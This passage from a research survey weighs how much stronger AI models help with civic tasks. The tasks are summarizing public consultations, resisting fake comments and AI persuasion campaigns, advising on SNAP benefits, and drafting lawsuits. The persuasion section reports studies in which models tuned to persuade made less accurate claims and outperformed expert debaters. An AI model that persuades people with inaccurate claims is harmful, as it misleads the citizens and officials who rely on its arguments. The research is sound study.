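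Recordings of public meetings are harder to summarize. Abrougui, Lechien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small-Scale LLMs Balance Content Accuracy and Speaker Faithfulness*, tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on French debates transcribed by speech-recognition software. Errors in the transcripts made the summaries significantly less accurate and less readable. Further training on clean material from the same field reduced invented content and helped the models name every speaker in far more debates. But the trained models still had difficulty with unfamiliar speakers and topics, which a town council gets after every election. A better transcript might help more than a larger model, since no model can reliably restore a name that the software transcribed wrongly.

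### Fluent summaries and faithful ones

A faithful summary reports what people wrote, without inventing support or attributing a view to the wrong person. "Residents want the high street closed to cars" is fluent but not faithful, because three of the six residents in the example oppose the closure.

Most of the evidence that small models are good enough concerns something closer to fluency than to faithfulness. DeliberationBank's raters compared summaries with their own views. Nobody asked them whether a summary matched the opinions it was based on, so an invented claim could pass if it sounded reasonable. In the health study, the judge chose the summary it preferred, and Cheng and colleagues warn that their method needs rigorous testing for invented content before it is used in practice. Abrougui and colleagues come closest to measuring faithfulness, and their results are the least reassuring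 for small models.

So the claim that this work is saturated is only partly right. Grouping people by votes doesn't depend on language models. Above a minimum size, larger models are only slightly better at writing summaries that people find acceptable. There is too little evidence to say how much a frontier model would improve the faithfulness of reports on long, noisy or technical discussions.

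An organizer can reduce the risk without a better model. Polis can list the statements most typical of each group in participants' own words, which avoids misquoting anyone, though the list may leave things out. A written summary could link each claim to the replies behind it so that a skeptical resident can look them up. Some organizers will want to run the model themselves because the replies are confidential, and a later section discusses who should host it.

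### Who gets left out

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether summaries neglect minority views. They collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. Every model's summaries were worse at representing people who said yes than at representing everyone else. The gap was about 0.02 on the question about how AI had changed people's lives and as much as 0.08, or over half a point on the five-point scale, on the question about tariffs.

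People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority, so the researchers also used software to pick out people whose opinions were unusual in content. This group overlapped by less than 10% with the people who thought they were in a minority. One person felt alone in being unsure about tariffs, a common view, while another thought tariffs would restart conversations about race and did not see this as unusual. Summaries represented the people with unusual opinions less well too. The gap across all ten questions was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, compared with about 0.001 for people picked at random.

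The gap therefore hardly varied between a model with 0.6 billion parameters and the strongest models in the study. This task is also saturated in the narrow sense, although the problem remains. Part of the gap is probably unavoidable, because a short summary of 1,000 opinions can't mention every rare one, so even a perfect summarizer would represent unusual views less well on average.

Changing how summaries are produced looks more promising than using a larger model. A city could ask for a separate summary of each opinion group, so that 50 residents with a distinct position get their own paragraph instead of a twentieth of a shared summary. This would help only people whose views form a recognizable group, and Polis never reports more than five groups. In DeliberationBank, summary quality stopped improving once a model had about 100 opinions to summarize. This suggests summarizing opinions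 in batches, though merging the batches could drop the rare views again. None of these studies tested whether either method closes the gap.

The choice of algorithm can matter to participants. Gelauff cites a randomized trial by Venkat (2024) with a nationally representative sample. It compared a summary from Polis with one from a method based on social choice theory, the mathematics of combining people's preferences. Participants felt better represented by the second summary. This doesn't show that the summary covered everyone's views, since a person can feel represented by a summary that omits someone else.

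Participants could also check the summary before it goes to the council. Someone whose view is missing is well placed to notice, and doesn't need AI to do so. An organizer could ask each person how well the summary represents them, as Zhu and colleagues did, and then compare the answers by opinion group, since the average could be 4 out of 5 even if the smallest group gave it a 2.

Getting people to come back is difficult. Only about 8.5% of Polis participants returned for a second session, although the software may count some returning visitors as new. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a Taiwanese consultation in which 104 people voted online and 44 chose to attend a workshop a few days later, where the online results guided the discussion. People who volunteer for a workshop may not be the ones whose views the summary left out, so an organizer would have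 to seek out and ask members of the smaller groups.

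## Fake participants and persuasion in public discussion

A consultation about closing a high street to cars is cooperative only while nobody has much to gain from a wrong result. A company that owns nearby car parks, for example, may profit if councillors misjudge what residents want. It can pay for comments in the names of people who never wrote them, or try to change the minds of real residents.

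### Fake comments before language models

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. An industry group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per comment, generating over 8.5 million of the fakes, according to The Republic's *NY AG*.

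The industry hired lead generators, companies that collect people's details for marketing, which offered prizes to attract people. CircleID's *18 Million of the 22 Million Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC* (2021) adds that companies paid by the industry impersonated millions of Americans, and that Congress received half a million fake letters. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) notes that the Attorney General found no evidence that the internet providers knew of the fraud or took a direct part in it. A company can apparently pay for public support without asking how its contractors produce it.

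Fake comments supported both sides of the net neutrality debate, and producing them didn't require an industry budget. A single college student apparently submitted about 7.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Fake comments were already cheap, so language models add more by making every letter different than by lowering the price. Ten thousand different letters are much harder for a clerk to identify as fake than ten thousand copies of one.

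### A flood of emails in Southern California

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, although its proposals usually attract fewer than ten comments. *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) traced the emails to CiviClick, which sells AI-powered campaign software. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, did not say who paid for it. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules.

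The newspaper first described the emails as AI-generated. CiviClick's chief executive then denied that AI had written them, but confirmed that the company offers this service and that other campaigns use it. Nobody has published proof either way.

It is also unclear how many comments were fake. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders and heard back from five. Two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of supposed senders who knew nothing about their letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Staff found other warning signs. Several messages under different names came from one CiviClick address, and another message thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written.

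Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. But GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* mentions other pressures, including a federal prosecutor's warning that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. About 250 people also attended the meeting, many of them worried about costs.

A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company working for a business group, the Bay Area Council, sent regulators at least 85 letters against a rule on gas water heaters. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not written the letters in their names. The Council denies using AI. Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, while the Council was campaigning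 against the rule. The Council did not say what the money was for.

### Why reading the comments won't expose the fakes

A text detector looks for differences between how people write and how models write. As models improve, the differences shrink. If half of a set of comments come from a model, the largest share that any detector can classify correctly is

(1 + d)/2,

where d is the statistical distance between the two kinds of writing. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. When d is 0.6, the limit is 80%. When d is 0.1, the limit is 55%, barely better than tossing a coin.

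A detector can work better by comparing many comments at once, because thousands of comments written from one instruction may make the same points in the same order. But the sender can vary the instructions or invent a different background for each supposed writer, and a stronger model will do this more convincingly.

Detectors also flag comments written by real people. If 1,000 of 10,000 comments come from AI, a detector that catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest will flag 900 AI comments and 450 human ones. A third of its flags will be wrong. Even a correct result wouldn't show whether a comment is fake, because a resident who writes poorly may use a chatbot to express a sincere opinion, and the fake comments of 2017 didn't require a language model.

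AI can also run groups of false accounts that hold conversations and agree with one another, so that a few operators look like a crowd. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. Where participants only vote, as in Polis, false accounts don't have to write well. If twelve false accounts joined the high street consultation and voted against later buses, which all six residents wanted, that proposal's common-ground score would fall from 0.64 to 0.19 or less.

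### Checking people instead of text

An agency can check for forged comments by asking the supposed authors whether they wrote them. After residents of three New Mexico cities said their names had falsely appeared on letters supporting a data center, the state's environment department began emailing each commenter to ask them to confirm or disown the comment. KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026) reports that about 42 of more than 17,500 comments may have been fraudulent, in a campaign that used human canvassers. The check works no matter how well a model writes. It fails if the forger supplies an email address they control, and an agency that discards every unconfirmed comment will lose comments from real people who don't open the email.

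Proof of personhood is a stronger check. It is a credential that shows its holder is a real person who has not already registered, ideally without revealing who they are. To issue one, an agency could mail a code to each resident, inspect identity documents or use a face or iris scan. A forger can't get more codes by using a better writing model, although a model that produces convincing faces or documents could defeat a video check. Real people could also sell their codes, but a campaign would need one seller for every false participant.

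These checks have drawbacks for honest people. Someone who wants to criticize the police or their employer may stay silent if an agency knows their identity, and people can't replace stolen face scans as they can a password. Issuers can reduce the privacy risk by having one body check identities and another receive the comments without names. This doesn't help people who lack a fixed address, documents or a smartphone. Some of them, such as applicants for food assistance, may be the people a rule affects most.

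Random selection avoids the need to check everyone. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes Deliberative Polls, which ask a random, representative sample of citizens for their opinions before and after they study an issue, discuss it in small groups and question experts. If an organizer draws names from a reliable register of residents, 20,000 false accounts cannot be selected. But if the organizer draws from a pool of online volunteers containing those 20,000 accounts and 1,000 real people, the false accounts will fill about 95% of the places.

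Random selection leaves most people out. Someone who knows about a dangerous junction may not be selected, and some people who are selected can't spare the time. The results also have sampling error, which was about four percentage points for one of the polls, with 523 participants. An agency could use random selection to estimate public opinion and still accept written comments for their facts and arguments, without counting how many people made each one.

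Rate limits cap how many comments one source can send. A limit of one comment per email address would have stopped the repeated messages from CiviClick's address, but new addresses cost almost nothing, so the limit works better with some proof of identity. A limit per internet connection can shut out people who share a library computer, and either limit can block a tenants' group that files comments for its members with their permission.

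The law can also help. In August 2026 California lawmakers passed a bill that prohibits knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026), the bill also means that agencies need not treat messages from AI as coming from people. Agencies still have to identify which messages came from AI, and a careless agency could ignore a sincere request for records that a citizen's AI assistant sent.

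### How much model strength adds to persuasion

None of these checks stops a campaign that persuades real residents, since their comments are genuine. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured what makes a language model persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group.

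Ten times as much training computation made a model about 1.6 points more persuasive. The trend was clear among open-weight models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. They found no reliable trend among companies' finished products, which also differ in post-training, the later training that shapes how a model responds. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the 3.2 points the overall trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation.

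The researchers also trained a model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would persuade a participant most, and sent that reply. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older of the two GPT-4o versions. But the small model relied on a version of GPT-4o, trained on more than 56,000 conversations, to choose its replies.

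Models told to provide facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. Giving a model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points, though *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites another study in which tailored messages were significantly more persuasive. The post-training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A rich campaign may therefore gain more from collecting data and testing its messages than from having the largest model.

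### AI against expert persuaders

The 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with people in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In three, participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The humans included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about something else, and how much further AI moved it.

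| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The AI lost its entire lead over them when the researchers made it write at human length and speed, about 55 words every 92 seconds instead of nearly 300 words almost at once. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. A website that hosts a public debate could set similar limits for everyone, which might reduce AI's advantage without anyone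 needing a better model.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with an AI or one of 18 professional fundraisers, and could then donate any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by less than 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The participants were also paid to have these conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. A campaign may struggle to get that much attention from a busy resident.

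Models can also change opinions without being instructed to persuade. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 US participants talk with one of six models. Most discussed policy proposals that earlier Deliberative Polls had covered, while a quarter discussed travel. On average, opinions in the policy group moved in the same direction as in the polls, and the travel group showed no such pattern. Unlike the polls, though, the AI conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. A chatbot may move people toward views they would reach by deliberating, but without their hearing from opponents.

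The six models, which ranged from GPT-5 to the inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not differ significantly in their effect on opinions. This is weak evidence that they are equally persuasive, because the researchers compared them separately on each of twelve topics, with only about 43 policy conversations per model per topic.

### Could a weaker assistant protect someone?

The people being persuaded in these experiments had no AI assistant of their own, so the results don't show whether a weaker assistant could protect someone from a stronger persuader. They do suggest that it might help people spot inaccurate claims. Participants in the 2026 study could barely tell which claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A cheap model with web search could check many such claims against published sources, which the persuader can't alter.

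The assistant wouldn't have to catch every false claim. In the 2025 study, each additional claim was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points, so missing one false claim would probably do little harm.

Claims that are true but one-sided are harder to defend against, because the assistant has to work out what the persuader left out. A stronger persuader can choose the facts that are hardest to answer, so a capability gap probably matters more here. Warning people that they are talking to an AI may not help. The 2026 study cites research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

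An assistant could also shorten what the persuader writes. Small models can already produce acceptable summaries, and cutting each 300-word reply to 50 words would partly recreate the condition in which AI lost its lead over the coached debaters, though the AI in that condition also had to write slowly. Even with both limits, it moved opinion about as much as the debaters did.

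## Claiming benefits and dealing with agencies

Working out whether someone qualifies for a public benefit often involves several rules, along with facts that the claimant hasn't mentioned. This makes it harder for a cheap model than looking up one rule, even though the rules are public and the task is usually cooperative.

### Why a question about savings is hard

SNAP's federal limits are fairly simple. A person living alone can have up to $3,000 in savings and, usually, an income of up to $1,729 a month. States differ because of an option called broad-based categorical eligibility. In an interview with WashU (2026), the news site of Washington University in St. Louis, Stephen Roll explains that states that link SNAP to services funded by another anti-poverty program can raise the income limit and loosen or drop the savings limit. Forty-six states use the option, but in different ways.

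Propel asks models whether someone who lost a job two months ago, has no income and has $10,000 in the bank can get SNAP (food stamps). The answer is yes in California, which doesn't apply a savings limit to most applicants, and no in Texas, where every applicant faces a limit below $10,000. If the user doesn't name a state, the model should ask which one or give an answer that covers both possibilities. Even "no, if your state has a limit" would be wrong, because Nebraska's limit is $25,000, as Guarino points out.

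Asking about both states helps because a model that always answers no will pass the Texas question. GPT-4o Mini and o3 Mini got Texas right, but they may only have been repeating the federal rule, since none of OpenAI's models got California right. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an inexpensive model, got both right, while the more advanced Gemini 2.5 Pro got Texas wrong. All of these models now lag behind newer ones, and two questions are too few to rank them. Across 25 test questions, Propel found that stronger models generally did better, with scores from 48% for GPT-4o Mini to 80% for both Gemini models.

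The right answer may also change soon. Texas Public Radio's *A proposed rule to cut 6 million people off SNAP* (2026) reports that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees SNAP, plans to restrict the states' option. If the plan takes effect, the federal savings limit will return in almost every state, and the answer for most Californians with $10,000 will become no. A powerful model that learned the old rule and can't search the web would then give worse advice than a weak model that looks up the new one.

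### How Public Benefits Bench works

The scenarios in Vals AI's benchmark cover all 50 states, Guam and the US Virgin Islands. They range from deciding whether to apply to disputing an overpayment, and one is about whether a one-time work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana. Each scenario has a list of points a good answer should include, between six and seven on average. A model's score is the share of these points it covers on a random subset of 230 questions, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of the answers are entirely right.

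In each test, one model tries to help a claimant played by GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.7 grades the conversation. In June, Vals AI tested models under four conditions: with no tools, with web search, with the chance to ask follow-up questions, and with both. It has tested models added since then only under the last condition. The table shows some of the 50 models ranked on October 12, 2026.

| Model | Kind | Score | Cost per test | Model's working time |
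|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Frontier | 76.9% | $3.95 | 30 min |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Frontier | 74.9% | $7.48 | 48 min |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Frontier | 69.8% | $2.79 | 26 min |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | Open-weight | 68.9% | $0.08 | 37 min |
| GLM 5.3 | Open-weight | 68.5% | $0.95 | 36 min |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | Open-weight | 67.6% | $0.03 | 21 min |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Cheaper commercial | 65.3% | $1.01 | 3 min |
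| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Cheaper commercial | 63.2% | $0.53 | 37 min |
| Inkling Small | Small, by its name | 59.4% | $0.10 | 9 min |
| Laguna XS.2 | Small, by its name | 41.4% | not listed | 5 min |

Vals AI doesn't list the models' sizes, so the ranking can't show how well a model that fits on a laptop would do.

Claude Opus 5 scored nine points higher than MiMo V2.6 Flash but cost more than a hundred times as much. The gap is probably too large to be chance, although the highest of fifty scores usually owes something to luck. Claude Opus 5 costs about four dollars a question, which is little to pay for advice about a benefit that may be worth hundreds of dollars a month. But a charity that answers 100,000 questions a year would pay about $395,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,000 for MiMo V2.6 Flash. Few claimants will wait half an hour for a chatbot to answer, though Vals AI notes that people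 who phone a state office often wait more than an hour.

The scores also depend on a fallible judge. Vals AI compared Claude Opus 4.7's grades with those of SNAP experts on just over 120 points. The judge failed 15 of the 82 points that the experts passed, and passed 7 of the 40 that they failed. If it makes mistakes at the same rates throughout, then

score = 0.817t + 0.175(1 − t),

where t is the share of points that experts would pass. A perfect set of answers would score only about 82%. Claude Opus 5's 77% would correspond to about 93% from the experts, and MiMo V2.6 Flash's 68% to about 78%. The sample is small, so the figure for Claude Opus 5 could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 100%. But grading mistakes of this kind make models look more alike than they are, and the real gap between these two may be closer to 15 points than 9.

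### Why Vals AI retired the first version

Vals AI no longer runs the first version of the benchmark, saying that performance "has saturated". That is an odd description, because better models were clearly still getting better results. Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 71.7%, almost ten points above the next model.

Vals AI doesn't explain the decision. The judge's mistakes would have kept scores below about 82%, but the current version uses the same judge, and Claude Opus 5 has since reached 77%. Both versions also have the same number of questions and grading points. The notice may be standard wording for a retired benchmark, and it isn't evidence that models have mastered SNAP.

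### What the model adds and what the tools add

The two versions give different impressions of which tools matter. These are the average scores across the models in each June study (13 in the archived version and 12 in the current one).

| Tools available | Archived version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 28.2% |
| Web search | 49.5% | 32.7% |
| Follow-up questions | 50.0% | 52.7% |
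| Both | 56.3% | 58.4% |

In the current version, follow-up questions add about 24 points and web search adds fewer than five. In the archived version, each adds about seven. Vals AI concludes from the newer figures that conversation matters far more than search, but the difference between versions is hard to interpret without knowing what changed.

Some of the gain from conversation may also come from hints in the simulated claimant's questions. In the sample conversation that Vals AI publishes, GPT-5.5 plays someone in Missouri who asks how long unused benefits stay on their card. It works from notes that a real claimant wouldn't have. The notes read much like a list of points that the answer should include, and GPT-5.5's follow-up questions touched on several of them.

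Tools can make up for a weaker model. In the current version, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.2% without tools and 54.3% with both, while the best score by any model without tools was 37.9%. In the archived version, a stronger model made up for the lack of tools. Claude Fable 5 scored 63.4% without any, more than any other model scored with both.

Vals AI argues that agencies' unpublished manuals and procedures are a bigger obstacle than weak models. The Missouri conversation supports this. The state's policy memos were behind a password, so the model couldn't determine whether spending a little money would stop older benefits from expiring. It advised the claimant to assume the stricter rule and spend each deposit within nine months. This was safe advice, but the judge gave the conversation only three points out of five.

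Still, none of the four conditions gave models official documents, so the benchmark can't show how much those documents would help. Models have also continued to improve without them. Claude Opus 5 scored nine points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 with the same tools.

A chatbot made by Nava, a company that builds government services, searches official policy documents and quotes them. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports that it got 85% of multiple-choice questions about California SNAP right, but only 76% when it had to answer in its own words. Nobody tested the same underlying model without the documents, so these figures don't show how much the documents affected its accuracy.

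### Asking the right questions

A claimant may not know which facts matter, so a useful assistant has to ask. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces BeNYfits, a benchmark that tests this skill. A model receives plain-English rules for some of 82 programs in New York City, questions a simulated household, and decides which programs the household qualifies for. The benchmark scores models by F1, which combines the share of approvals that are correct with the share of eligible cases the model finds. A perfect score is 100, and random guessing scored about 36.

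GPT-4o scored 38 when it simply asked questions and then decided. Models asked for a child's age without checking that there was a child, left out other members of the household, or decided before they had enough information.

The researchers then built ProADA, a system that separates the rules from the conversation. GPT-4o turns each benefit's rules into a short computer program, which runs on an empty record and stops at the first missing fact, such as the claimant's age. A language model asks for that fact and adds the answer to the record, then the program runs again, and this repeats until the program reaches a decision. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 34 on its own and 46 with ProADA, which was higher than GPT-4o's score on its own. GPT-4o scored 56 when it also handled the conversation within ProADA.

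The small model did well partly because a stronger one had already done the hardest work, which was writing the program. That work has to be done only once per set of rules, so an advice service could pay for a frontier model to do it and use a cheap model to talk to thousands of people. The conversations could also stay on the service's own computers, which matters when people ask about domestic violence or HIV.

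### Eligibility rules written as code

Agencies or charities can also write and publish these programs, an approach known as rules as code. The savings rule takes only a few lines. The program looks up the limit for the claimant's state and household, and the claimant passes if there is no limit or if their savings don't exceed it. Most Californians currently have no limit, while in Nebraska it is $25,000. If the USDA's proposal takes effect, someone will have to change the entries for most states, but no one will have to retrain a model. The model only has to interpret "about ten grand" as $10,000, which is much easier than recalling SNAP policy.

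Code gives the same answer to everyone with the same facts, and an adviser can check exactly which condition a claimant failed. But it also repeats a programmer's mistake for everyone. ProADA had no way to continue when a claimant answered "I don't know", and no program can settle in advance what an official will accept as a good reason for missing an interview.

Someone also has to keep the figures up to date, which can be difficult. Maine's *SNAP Rule #244* proposed figures that would apply retroactively from October 2025, while federal approval for some of them was still pending. A frontier model can't remove that uncertainty, but a program can mark the unapproved figures as provisional.

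### How caseworkers use a chatbot's answers

Many claimants get help from a caseworker at a charity, who might catch a chatbot's mistakes. Gosciak and colleagues tested this with 125 caseworkers at nonprofits in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP program. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw a suggestion from a simulated chatbot with each question. The researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, so the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

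Caseworkers got 49% right when they worked alone, 57% with chatbots that were 53–73% accurate, 73% with chatbots that were 80–93% accurate, and 76% with chatbots that were 96–100% accurate. The most accurate chatbots helped only slightly more than the fairly accurate ones because caseworkers often rejected correct suggestions, and their impression of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy.

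The effect of each suggestion depended on how hard the question was. These figures cover the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Caseworkers' accuracy | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 75% | 54% | 22% |
| Correct suggestion | 85% | 79% | 68% |
| Wrong suggestion | 30% | 22% | 13% |

It is possible to estimate from the table how accurate a chatbot must be to do more good than harm. The minimum is

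(accuracy with no suggestion − accuracy with a wrong one)/(accuracy with a correct one − accuracy with a wrong one).

This gives about 81% for easy questions, 56% for medium ones and 17% for hard ones. The estimate for easy questions is especially rough because there were only four. A weak chatbot can help caseworkers with questions they can't answer, but it can also make them worse at the ones they already know how to answer.

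The experiment's conditions favored chatbots more than ordinary work would. SNAP experts had picked the clearest correct suggestions, and caseworkers didn't have to write their own prompts. But caseworkers weren't given policy quotations to check, and these might have helped them reject wrong suggestions. Organizations that want to test a chatbot on similar material can use Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues' *SNAP_scenarios*, a set of 500 of these questions. The researchers hold back another 270 in case a model's training data already included the public ones.

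### Propel's trials with SNAP recipients

Propel's app lets people check their SNAP balance. Each month, about 200,000 of its 5 million users don't receive a deposit they expected. Many are still eligible but forgot a form or a signature. Sending the missing form might be enough to fix the problem, but if they panic and reapply instead, they may wait another 30 days.

Guarino's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes two trials. In one, about 1,300 Californians used an online form that asked a fixed series of questions and suggested what to do. AI wrote the form's code, and staff edited it before launch. In the other, in spring 2025, about 1,000 people across the country used a chatbot with a detailed written guide to SNAP problems. In both trials, people who used the tool got their benefits back sooner than a randomly chosen control group and were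 more likely to do so in the same month.

Guarino calls these gains "modest but meaningful" but gives no figures, and Propel was testing its own product. Still, the form succeeded without a language model talking to users, so a good set of questions may matter more than the model for a common problem with a few known causes. The chatbot was more flexible. When one user began writing in Haitian Creole, it replied in the same language.

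### A wrong answer or no help at all

Wrongly telling someone that they don't qualify for a benefit usually does more harm than wrongly telling them that they do, because no official sees the case of someone who never applies. A cautious assistant should therefore tell people in doubt to apply. Toles and colleagues similarly advise developers to weigh the harm of false approvals against that of false refusals.

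An imperfect assistant can be better than none. Suppose a chatbot tells 75% of eligible people to apply and wrongly discourages the rest, and everyone follows its advice. The chatbot raises the share who apply if only half would have applied on their own, but lowers it if 90% would have. The same model could therefore help people who have no other source of advice and hurt those who were already going to apply.

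The agency can also be wrong. CWS's *Federal Food Assistance Eligibility Changes Impacting Refugees and Immigrants* reports that, after contradictory federal guidance, several states wrongly applied a five-year waiting period to refugees who had become permanent residents. A chatbot would mislead claimants if it repeated those states' instructions, but might give them grounds for an appeal if it read the law correctly.

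Claimants need a person to answer some questions. For example, if a county office doesn't publish its procedure for rescheduling missed interviews, a model can't find it out, and should tell the claimant that and say whom to contact. Maryland publishes a file that lists the official channels AI models should send people to for certain topics. Caseworkers don't always answer correctly, as the Los Angeles experiment showed, but they can phone the office or look at the claimant's letters.

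It also takes staff. USDA's *Proposed Rule* (2026) would put into regulation a cut from 50% to 25% in the federal share of states' SNAP administrative costs, starting in fiscal year 2027. Propel kept its trials small partly so its team could contact people whose problems the chatbot couldn't solve. That was manageable with about 1,000 users but would be much harder with the 200,000 who miss a deposit each month.

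## Lawsuits and appeals before a neutral decider

Someone who believes an employer or health insurer has broken the rules can ask a neutral decider to settle the dispute, but they must first put their case in writing. AI makes this much cheaper. In US federal courts, many more people now sue without a lawyer, but they rarely win. Health insurance appeals look more promising. Few patients appeal a denial, but insurers often reverse the decision when they do.

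### More people are suing without a lawyer

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since 2005, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share rose to 14.5% in fiscal year 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year before 2023 to 41,490 in 2025. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise in a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings.

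Almost all the growth came from people who sue. Self-represented plaintiffs filed about 19,700 cases a year between 2015 and 2022 and 39,167 in 2025, while the number of defendants without a lawyer fell slightly. The growth was largest in types of case that people often brought without a lawyer before AI, such as civil rights and foreclosure. A civil rights complaint is largely an account of what happened, which a chatbot can help someone write. The number of people bringing patent cases without a lawyer has grown little, since those cases need expert witnesses and months of argument over evidence.

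These cases also make more work for the courts. Clerks log every motion, order and hearing in a case's docket. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases in the 54 courts with full data generated 158% more docket entries in total in their first 180 days than the pre-AI average. The average self-represented case had 23.3 entries, up from 16.9. The average for cases with lawyers on both sides also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5, so lawyers may be using AI to write more too. Cases didn't take longer to finish, but Congress sets the number of federal judges, which has grown little since 1990.

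### Whether AI caused the rise

Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year, through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers and probably has too few from self-represented plaintiffs, so it can't show how many of them used AI. Shah and Levy say they can't prove that AI caused the rise in lawsuits, but that the rise is hard to explain without it.

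Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the original paper overlooks other causes of the rise in self-represented cases. Household debt and missed payments were rising, so fewer people could afford lawyers. Federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf also pulled back in 2025, the year these cases increased most.

Neither explanation fits the whole pattern. People who fall behind on debts usually get sued, so debt problems would produce more defendants without lawyers, but their number fell. The retreat of federal agencies may have contributed in 2025, but the share of self-represented cases had already reached 14.5% by September 2024. Georgetown Law also points to the Great Recession and its aftermath, and says self-represented filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012. Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*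 gives a rise of nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. Both increases are well below the recent 79%, but they show that the number can rise without AI.

Georgetown Law's doubts about detectors are harder to answer. Detectors can miss paraphrased AI text and may wrongly flag people writing in a second language. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers therefore calibrated their detectors with filings in which judges had found invented citations, since AI had almost certainly helped write those, and then estimated that AI had helped with more than a third of the county's complaints in 2026. Law360's *Stanford Estimates Ballooning Use Of AI In Okla., Calif. Courts* puts the share at 72% for people without lawyers and 34%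 for lawyers.

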